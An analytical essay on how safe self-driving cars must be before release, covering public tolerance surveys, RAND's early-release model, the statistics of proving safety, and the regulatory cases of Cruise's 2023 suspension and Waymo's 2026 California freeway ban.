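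If people believed the safety figures, understood them and knew who was responsible, any extra safety they still demanded from machines would reflect a moral distinction. To measure it, researchers would have to ask about rules for everybody, since a question about a person's own ride also involves self-interest. They would also have to vary the victim, for instance by comparing a passenger who chose the car with a pedestrian whom a human driver would have spared. None of the experiments described here does this. For now, doubt about the machine's performance explains the extra demand better than a belief that deaths caused by machines count for more, but this conclusion rests on two student samples and a question that students could read in more than one way.

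### From surveys to rides

Liu's and Shariff's respondents were mostly judging cars they had never ridden in. Stated fear can also change quickly. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles.

Slotkin reports that people who have ridden in driverless cars are far more confident in them than people who have not, though he gives no figures. Riding may well reassure people, but frightened people tend not to book a ride, so some of the difference would exist even if riding had no effect. A company could separate the two effects by giving free rides to a random half of volunteers and then asking them all Liu's questions.

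Even people who believe the statistics can feel uneasy. Slotkin had argued in The New York Times that resistance to driverless cars was causing deaths. A month later, his Waymo stopped behind a dumpster and stayed there through a green light, and he began to wonder whether he had been too certain. Liu and colleagues found something similar with the taxi that was five times as safe, which people accepted as readily as a human driver but still dreaded more.

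The ratio from the surveys does not seem to predict how people respond to real cars. By Waymo's own figures, which Slotkin cites, its cars have 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers on the same roads, which would make them about 17 times as safe on that measure. This is well above the survey threshold of four or five times as safe, yet Slotkin says strong safety data has not led to more trust. Many people have probably never seen the figures, and others may not believe them because they come from the company itself.

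Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to tolerance. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of passengers who go from nervous to comfortable very quickly, and then perhaps trust the car too much. Fatal crashes are so rare that passengers can learn almost nothing from a hundred uneventful rides about whether a robotaxi is more or less deadly than a human driver. They do see that the car stops smoothly at red lights, which may be what changes their minds.

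Ridership also leaves out people who share the road with self-driving cars but haven't chosen to ride in them. Some people attacked the cars after the Uber death in 2018, but a regulator who wants the views of pedestrians who dislike robotaxis and do nothing about it still has to ask them.

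## RAND's model of releasing self-driving cars early

If regulators keep self-driving cars off the road until they are four or five times as safe as human drivers, people will go on dying in ordinary crashes. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation, estimated how many more people could die during a long wait. It compared releasing the cars once their death rate is 10% below the average human driver's with waiting until it is 75% or 90% below. A car with a 75% lower death rate is four times as safe, so the 75% policy is close to what the Chinese and Korean surveys suggest people want.

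### How the model works

The model estimates road deaths in each future year with and without self-driving cars. The user supplies the assumptions; the model does not predict how the technology will develop. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists these assumptions: how fast travel grows, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, how quickly self-driving cars spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at launch and later, and whether cars already on the road receive the improvements. Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 futures.

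Releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting in most of these futures in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. These results cover only the futures that Kalra and Groves chose to test.

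RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In one, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of all driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers are less hesitant, so the cars do 80% of all driving after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

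### Where the savings come from

A much simpler model gives almost the same ratio between the two policies. Suppose human drivers alone would kill 40,000 people a year for the next 50 years. The lives saved each year are then

40,000 × (self-driving share of miles) × (reduction in the death rate).

In the early-release scenario, self-driving cars' share of driving rises in a straight line from 0 to 80% over 40 years, and the cars go from 10% to 90% safer than human drivers over the first 15. In the waiting scenario, there are no self-driving cars for 20 years, and then cars that are 90% safer take 30 years to reach an 80% share.

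| Year | Early release: share of miles | Early release: reduction in death rate | Early release: lives saved that year | Waiting: share of miles | Waiting: lives saved that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 37% | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 63% | 5,100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 40% | 90% | 14,400 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 60% | 90% | 21,600 | 27% | 9,600 |
| 40 | 80% | 90% | 28,800 | 53% | 19,200 |
| 50 | 80% | 90% | 28,800 | 80% | 28,800 |
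| Total over 50 years | | | 840,000 | | 432,000 |

RAND's totals are about a third higher, probably mainly because its scenario assumes that travel will grow.

Early release saves 408,000 more lives than waiting. The cars save fewer than 3,000 lives in the first five years, when they are only slightly safer than people. Most of the gain, 288,000 lives, comes after year 20. By then the cars are equally safe under both policies, but early release has put more of them on the road because adoption is slow and started sooner.

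The car's safety at launch therefore hardly affects the total. A car that was 10% more dangerous than human drivers at first but 90% safer by year 15 would kill about 30 extra people in the first 18 months and save 834,000 lives over 50 years. Kalra and Groves did not propose releasing such a car, but by this arithmetic, releasing it would save more lives than waiting 20 years. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that such a release would put today's road users at greater risk for the benefit of future ones, which they call ethically controversial.

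### Learning without deployment

Early release does better in the model partly because Kalra and Groves assume that the cars would otherwise take a long time to become nearly perfect. They acknowledge that waiting could do about as well if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they find this implausible because the software learns from experience on the road and test fleets in 2017 were small.

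In the simple model, waiting saves more lives if developers can make the car 90% safer in less than about six years of testing. A five-year wait would save 864,000 lives, compared with 840,000 for early release. This assumes that buyers adopt a nearly perfect car faster, so it reaches its 80% share in 30 years. If it took 40 years, like the early car, waiting more than ten months would save fewer lives than early release.

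RAND's two published scenarios involve people buying self-driving cars, but so far companies have mostly run them in commercial fleets. A robotaxi company can gain experience in a few cities without selling any cars. That makes fast learning before wide release more plausible than it looked in 2017, although a company that operates only in sunny cities may learn little about driving in snow.

### When a backlash reverses the ranking

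The model also assumes that an early crash will not stop people from using the cars. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Suppose a notorious crash soon after launch leads to a ban, and adoption starts again from zero when the ban ends. Everything in the early-release columns then shifts later, and the 50-year total loses its final years, each worth 28,800 lives. A ten-year ban cuts the total from 840,000 lives saved to 552,000, still more than the 432,000 saved by waiting 20 years. A 15-year ban cuts it to 417,000, slightly less than waiting saves. If engineers kept improving the cars during the ban, the two policies would save about the same number of lives.

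A regulator is more likely to be choosing between release now and a few more years of testing. Suppose three more years would rule out a backlash without making the car any safer. Waiting then saves 753,600 lives. If the chance of a ten-year ban after immediate release is *q*, the expected number of lives saved by releasing now is

840,000 − 288,000*q*.

This falls below 753,600 when *q* is more than 30%, the length of the wait divided by the length of the ban. But more testing would rarely remove the risk of a ban altogether. If it only cut that risk from 40% to 20%, immediate release would still save more lives.

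Both the chance of a ban and its length are guesses. Public fear of self-driving cars rose after the Uber death in 2018, but other companies had driverless taxis on public roads within a few years, so one death does not necessarily delay the industry by a decade. Waiting for a nearly perfect car would not rule out a backlash either, because such a car would also eventually kill someone.

### Why test driving cannot prove that a car is safer

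A regulator who adopts the 10% policy needs to know when a car is 10% safer than the average human driver. Kalra and her colleague Susan Paddock had already shown in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how difficult this is to determine.

Suppose a car kills *r* people per mile on average. The chance that it drives *n* miles without killing anyone is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs a record so clean that a car with a rate of *r* would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

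exp(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3/*r*.

If self-driving cars travel *n* miles without a death, their death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile, with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock set that limit at the 2013 human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If they killed one person along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

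This test would also keep many good cars off the road. A car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so it would fail the test nearly four times out of five.

A test that allows for some deaths and compares the car's death rate with that of human drivers takes far more driving than a test that allows for none. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a car with a death rate 20% lower than human drivers' would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer. They repeated both calculations for injuries and for all reported crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

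| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To show that a car 20% better than human drivers is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

By the formula in "Driving to Safety", a car that is only 10% better than human drivers, as in RAND's early-release policy, would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that it causes fewer deaths. A car that is 90% better would have a 74% chance of passing a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. The smaller the improvement over human drivers, the more evidence it takes to prove. A regulator who would accept a 10% improvement but insists on statistical proof could therefore wait longer than one who demands a nearly perfect car.

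Wide release would soon settle the question. In the simple model, the cars would cover 51 billion miles within about 15 months of going on sale. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) says that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in only six weeks. She concludes that widespread deployment is the true test, and that it might never happen if the standards for allowing it are too strict.

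### Injuries as an earlier signal

Human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for every death, so a company can compare injury rates years before it can compare death rates. But a lower injury rate doesn't guarantee a lower death rate. A self-driving car might have fewer but more severe crashes, halving the injury rate from 77 to 38.5 per 100 million miles but causing one death for every 30 injuries. It would then cause 1.28 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for human drivers, but the early data would show only the drop in injuries.

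The police figures for human drivers also omit unreported injuries. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that including them raises the injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles. A company that recorded every injury would therefore look about a third worse than it should against the police figures.

Many cars can also fail together, as in the San Francisco power cut. Koopman and Widen note that a bad software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. Predictions from past injuries usually assume that crashes are independent, which is reasonable for human drivers because they do not all change how they drive at once. After each update, it is also unclear how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence of safety.

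Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the industry claims success too early. He writes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026) that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths. A company that claims to have reduced deaths is therefore relying on a prediction. The lack of data does not show that the cars are dangerous, and the injury data are still useful evidence.

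### Safer than which driver

Comparing a self-driving car with the average human driver can make the car seem safer than it is, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, used a study that recorded more than 3,500 people as they drove and estimated that a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver crashes 33% less than average. A car that crashed 10% less than average would still crash about 35% more than that driver.

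The average also includes old cars. Koopman and Widen imagine a self-driving car whose whole advantage comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Suppose people would have 100 fatal crashes in ordinary cars and 80 in cars with the braking system, while the computer would have 90 in those same cars. The self-driving car meets the 10% threshold, yet there would be fewer crashes if people drove it. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. A regulator who found one should consider requiring the braking system in ordinary cars, which would save more lives than releasing the self-driving ones.

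### Who dies, and how

Koopman's other objections would apply even if everyone knew the death rate exactly. He asks readers to imagine that self-driving cars replace all human drivers and cut American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a car speeding through a red light. He expects these deaths to dominate the news, "for good reason". The cars would violate his constraint against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, so he would reject them however many lives they saved overall.

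This deliberately extreme example shows why a regulator should look for patterns within the total. It is a weaker reason to withhold the cars, because a ban would bring back 40,000 deaths a year. The obvious response would be to keep the cars out of school zones until somebody fixed the fault. A constraint is easier to defend if a company can meet it quickly, by changing the software or restricting where the cars go, than if ordinary crashes would continue for years in the meantime.

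Koopman and Widen also argue that a good average does not excuse negligent driving. Courts judge the particular case, so a person who has saved 1,000 lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide". If a computer runs a red light and kills someone, Koopman and Widen want the manufacturer to be held responsible as a human driver would be. That seems right, but it mainly settles who should pay or face punishment after a crash. A surgeon who negligently kills one patient can owe damages even if closing the hospital would kill many more. Repeated negligence is different, because a fleet that keeps running red lights has a fault its maker could probably repair. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) adds a practical reason to insist on good behaviour, since the cars can improve safety only if the public trusts them enough to use them.

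Defenders of the net measure reply that waiting is already causing harm. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and compares self-driving cars with airbags, which had killed an estimated 320 people by 2009 and, by a separate estimate, had saved about 50,000 by 2017. Early airbags were especially dangerous to some occupants, such as people sitting out of position, and manufacturers redesigned them while they were in use. Under Koopman's rule, a regulator who had known about this danger might have kept airbags out of cars.

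Scanlon and colleagues also note that researchers can break the results down by road, weather and type of victim, which lets them see harm to pedestrians that might not show up in a net rate. Studying smaller groups takes more data, though. Pedestrians make up nearly a fifth of American road deaths, so a zero-death test for pedestrians alone would take about 1.5 billion miles, compared with 275 million for all road deaths.

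Some of the people making the case for release have a stake in it. Scanlon and colleagues work for Waymo. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said this had no influence on the report. Koopman, a critic of RAND's case, agrees that once a car is no worse than human drivers on average, regulators should not delay its release to improve that average further. He disagrees with RAND mostly about what else the car must do and how anyone would know that it had matched the human average.

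### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose a way to release cars before the proof exists. Kalra and Groves assumed that everyone knows how safe the car is at launch and explored how fast it might improve afterwards. Koopman and Wagner start from the opposite problem, a car that its developers expect to be safer than human drivers but with too much uncertainty to be confident. They would allow its release if the developer

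- has tested it as far as is practicable, on the road and in simulation;
- has followed established engineering standards;
- monitors the cars closely in use and corrects the causes of near misses without waiting for deaths;
- has a safety culture strong enough to make all this believable.

The developer needs less confidence at launch because it accepts a stricter duty to find and fix problems afterwards. This lowers *H* in the general decision rule, and so lowers the threshold.

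Monitoring matters because even very large tests can miss rare hazards. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer with 100 million miles of road data. A hazard that occurs once every 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of never appearing in that data. If there are 50 such hazards, about 18 will be missing from the data, and the cars will meet one of these every 5.4 million miles on average. If one encounter in ten is fatal, these missing hazards alone will cause a death every 54 million miles, while human drivers average one every 84 million.

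A small pilot limits the damage while the developer looks for such hazards. Suppose 300 cars each drive 50,000 miles in a year, 15 million miles in total. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to injure about 12 people and kill 0.18. If the cars were four times as dangerous, they would injure about 46 people, which the company should notice within months, and would cause about one extra death every two years on average. The pilot would be too small to show that the cars were 10% worse than human drivers, but with so few cars the difference would hardly matter. As the fleet grows, small differences in safety cause more deaths but also become easier to measure. This favours expanding in steps, with a review before each one, much like the adaptive regulation that Kalra and Paddock recommend.

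The proposal is less clear about when to refuse a release, because Koopman and Wagner do not specify how much confidence is enough for a first one and an outsider can't easily check a company's safety culture. They warn developers against setting a low standard at launch and relying on updates to fix the bugs, but a company short of money will be tempted to do that. A regulator would need the company's data to detect this. American rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars have driven, so nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate unless it publishes its mileage. As far as Scanlon and colleagues knew in December 2025, only Waymo had released both crash and mileage data for researchers to use.

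## Cruise and Waymo before the California regulator

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may run driverless cars on the state's roads. It gave Waymo and Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), permits for commercial service on September 30, 2021 (California DMV, 2021). Two years later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after incidents in which, according to Waymo, the cars hit nothing and injured no one.

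### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her, then stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the software had detected a person but classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over with her pinned underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph according to Bloomberg News. She suffered severe injuries.

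A human driver might also have hit her, because she landed directly in front of the car. But Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking, as quoted in IoT World Today. By dragging her, the car therefore probably caused injuries that a human driver would not have caused.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day, and accounts of the meeting differ. The California DMV wrote in its suspension order that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any later movement. Cruise, summarising Quinn Emanuel's report, said that staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. Internet problems may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody disputes that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging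 aloud. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. But it also found "a fundamental misapprehension" of what Cruise owed its regulators (OPB, *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024). The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that GM was also a client of Quinn Emanuel, and that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

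On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, but let it keep testing with safety drivers. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars everywhere, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of giving federal investigators a false report. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

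### Harm or concealment

All three fines, about $2.1 million in total, were for Cruise's reporting, not its driving. They were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on the company. The suspension did far more damage, but it is harder to tell how much the driving and the reporting each contributed to it. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* cites both the cars' performance, which the agency judged unsafe, and the misrepresentation of safety information. The DMV learned of the dragging and the omission at the same time, so the timing does not help separate their effects.

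If Cruise had described the dragging on October 3, the California DMV would probably still have wanted the pullover software changed, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to do that. The pause would likely have lasted weeks or months. The concealment gave the DMV a reason to keep the cars off the road after that repair. The DMV wrote in its order that the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars effectively and in time.

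Even a regulator that gives machine-caused harm no extra weight (*w* = 1) could have suspended Cruise for this reason. A regulator relies on the company for most of the evidence that a car is safe. If the company leaves out the worst part of a crash, the regulator should lower *p*, its confidence that the car is safer than human drivers. It should also raise *H*, the harm from a wrongful approval, because it will be slower to discover the next fault.

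The suspension would still have done harm if Cruise's cars had been much safer than human drivers, but the public data do not suggest that they were. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted 38 crashes in 2023 that involved a driverless Cruise car and that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Human drivers in the areas studied had 4.09 reported crashes per million miles that year, or 38 in about 9.3 million miles. Cruise had announced only about 5 million driverless miles in total by that autumn. Its cars may have crashed nearly twice as often as human drivers, though they drove mainly in central San Francisco and often at night, when people also crash more.

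The obvious precedent is the death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee supervising the car was looking at a phone. Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programs. That describes what happened, but in both cases the company's conduct gave regulators a reason to act beyond the harm itself.

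### Waymo's record

Waymo has much better evidence of its cars' safety than Cruise ever published. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about three where human drivers would have had 58, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

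The IIHS study covers fewer miles, but its researchers do not work for Waymo. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from 2021 to 2024, many of them duplicates, and narrowed these to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes, and counted each "maybe" as a "yes".

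This left 64 crashes for driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The table compares the results by city. The IIHS injury figures come from the study's crash rates and are based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

| Area | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis (to June 2026) | Injury crashes, IIHS (2021–24) | All police-reportable crashes, IIHS (2021–24) |
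|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 81% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 76% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 77% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | None recorded | 3% more |
| All areas studied | 82% fewer | 81% fewer | 68% fewer |

The Austin result means very little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had 1.9 reportable crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been about half the human rate. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 21 million miles.

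San Francisco is more informative because it is Waymo's best large city by the company's own analysis, while IIHS found only a modest reduction in crashes there.

### Building the human benchmark

Much of that disagreement comes from the human crash rates used for comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS uses 1.27. Both rates exclude freeways. But the IIHS rate, from Teoh and colleagues, covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco itself. Waymo uses data from the counties it serves and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

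Waymo's method is fairer in principle, since a taxi in a crowded city centre faces more danger than a commuter in a suburb. But if Waymo's latest San Francisco record were compared with the regional rate, with an allowance for unreported crashes, the advantage would fall from 90% to about 64%. The cars would still look much safer than people, but a regulator should recognize that the 90% figure depends on the choice of benchmark.

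Waymo also raises the overall human injury rate to account for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would be 74%. The estimate is national, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the comparison understates its advantage if some of those also go unreported.

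Many of Waymo's cars also have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed. This lowers the overall injury rate even if the driving is no better, although it doesn't affect pedestrian injuries. Airbags deploy even in an empty Waymo, and the rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was also 82% lower, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction.

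Crash comparisons that ignore time of day put Waymo at a disadvantage. Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research* that Waymo's cars drive about four times as large a share of their miles overnight as human drivers do. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average. Waymo's researchers matched location, day and hour over 127 million miles and estimated that its cars had avoided 359 injury crashes, more than half of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

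Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises a different objection. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, quotes his warning that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may reveal little about the present car. Waymo does pool the miles from all its versions, but most of those miles are recent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million, so 37% of the miles date from the first half of 2026.

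At that pace, about 17 million miles a month, Waymo has roughly 11 injury crashes a month where human drivers would have 63. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the increase would be noticeable within weeks. But an update that raised the crash rate by 20% would add only about two crashes a month, which could easily be mistaken for chance.

Some critics accept the comparison but think it sets too low a bar. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Waymo would also meet a considerably stricter one. Goodall's sober, attentive driver crashes a third less than average. If injuries fell in proportion, that driver would have about 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, nearly four times Waymo's rate. Modern safety equipment does not explain the gap, since a study of insurance claims over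 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. These results largely answer Koopman and Widen's worry about a risk subsidy for Waymo's cars, at least for injuries. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths.

The two analyses together make a strong case that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts this "on a limited scale" but adds that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. His researchers had to read hundreds of descriptions by hand, which will become impractical as fleets grow.

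### Mistakes that crash rates miss

During the same period, Waymo's cars made mistakes that people could notice without statistics. Several stopped at dark intersections during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. That month Waymo issued a recall over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses. In January 2026 a car struck a child near a school, and in May Waymo issued another recall after cars drove into flooded roads. It issued another in June over closed freeway construction zones, which was the fleet's sixth according to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

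Of these failures, the collision with the child near the school does not need to be considered separately, because the injury rate already includes it and is still far below the rate for human drivers.

Crash rates are much less useful for judging how cars behave around school buses. A car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody, so the error doesn't affect the injury rate. If a car does this once in a thousand encounters, and a child is in the way once in a thousand of those times, a company could run it for years without injuring a child. A robotaxi blocking an intersection might also delay an ambulance without hitting anything, and any harm to the patient would not appear in Waymo's crash data. Some visible errors are therefore early signs of harm that the statistics have not yet recorded.

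When Waymo's cars illegally pass a stopped school bus, how much that should worry a regulator depends on how often human drivers do the same. Human drivers do it often, but hardly anyone records it. Waymo's cars carry cameras and a company name, so people notice when they do it. A fair comparison would need to know how often human drivers make this mistake, as well as how often they crash.

### Construction zones

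Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. The company states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that one car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The software had failed to recognise the zone or had prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard.

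Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day and recalled the software on all 3,871 cars capable of it. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the update on June 16 and began to resume freeway operations on June 25. Sataua says freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

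On November 5 three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that on November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from freeways under both its commercial and driverless testing permits. A spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

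*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had involved no injuries or collisions. Waymo also paused driverless freeway service in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had the service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. As of November 18, the ban was in force, and Waymo was still carrying passengers on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

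### The case that the ban was excessive

The DMV acted against Waymo over events in which nobody was hurt, although the company has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. When a human driver strays into a closed lane and drives out again, nobody records it, so nobody knows whether Waymo does this more often than people do. Crashes in American work zones kill roughly 900 people a year, and human drivers cause nearly all of them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions that a clip of the car at the police traffic break had gone viral. Such publicity could push an agency to act too soon.

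The repair may also have partly worked. In publicly described incidents, 13 cars entered construction zones in about 27 weeks of freeway service before the May halt, and three did in the 19 weeks after freeway driving resumed. That would be a drop of about two thirds in the weekly rate.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the cars arrived in groups. Three cars following one another into the same closure suggest a shared fault rather than three separate ones, so the number of dates is a better guide than the number of cars. Cars entered zones on three dates before the repair and on one date after it. If nothing had improved and the amount of driving each week had stayed the same, the earlier rate would predict about two such dates in 19 weeks, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 37%.

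### The case that the ban was justified

Waymo's crash comparisons cover only surface streets, so they cannot show that its cars are safe on freeways. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. Teoh and colleagues also excluded freeways, because driverless Waymos did not use them during the study period. The 82%, 95% and 68% reductions are good evidence for letting the cars keep driving on city streets, as the DMV did.

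Road workers also differ from passengers because they gain little from someone else's robotaxi trip and rely on cones to keep traffic out of the closed lane where they stand. Koopman and Widen's constraints are meant to prevent this sort of shift in risk. The ban covers only the type of road where the DMV found the fault, and Waymo can end it by fixing the software.

Most importantly, Waymo had already said it had fixed the problem. When the same kind of fault came back, the DMV had less reason to believe the next repair would work. Cruise's concealment had also reduced the agency's confidence, but Waymo does not appear to have hidden anything, and it received a much narrower restriction.

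The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the fault is harmless. At least 16 Waymos entered construction zones in 2026 with no reported collision. Even if the entries were independent, 16 without a collision would only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a fatal crash is below about 17% per entry. A much smaller chance could justify the ban.

To see how small, start with the deaths that freeway robotaxis might prevent. Awan reports that the rate of fatal crashes for human drivers in large American urban areas is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. If freeways carry about a third of all traffic, that ratio and the 2024 national average imply roughly 0.6 deaths per 100 million freeway miles. Suppose Waymo's cars drove 10 million freeway miles over the period of the 16 entries. Human drivers would have killed about 0.06 people over that distance. Let *c* be the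 chance that an entry kills someone. Even if the cars prevented every ordinary freeway death, they would do more harm than good when

16*cw* > 0.06.

At *w* = 1, that means a *c* above about 1 in 270, and at *w* = 4, above about 1 in 1,070. Nobody has published an estimate of *c*, but 1 in 270 does not seem absurdly high for a car driving at speed through a place where people work on foot. The result depends on the assumed mileage. With 50 million freeway miles, *c* would have to exceed about 1 in 53 at *w* = 1, which would make the ban harder to defend.

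Withholding freeway rides also does less harm than the comparison with human drivers suggests, because many passengers can still take a Waymo on ordinary streets. Human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles on those streets. If Waymo reduces deaths as much as it reduces injuries, its rate would be about 0.25, which is lower than the human rate on freeways. These passengers' trips would take longer but might be at least as safe as a human-driven taxi ride on the freeway. The ban does more harm if they drive themselves instead.

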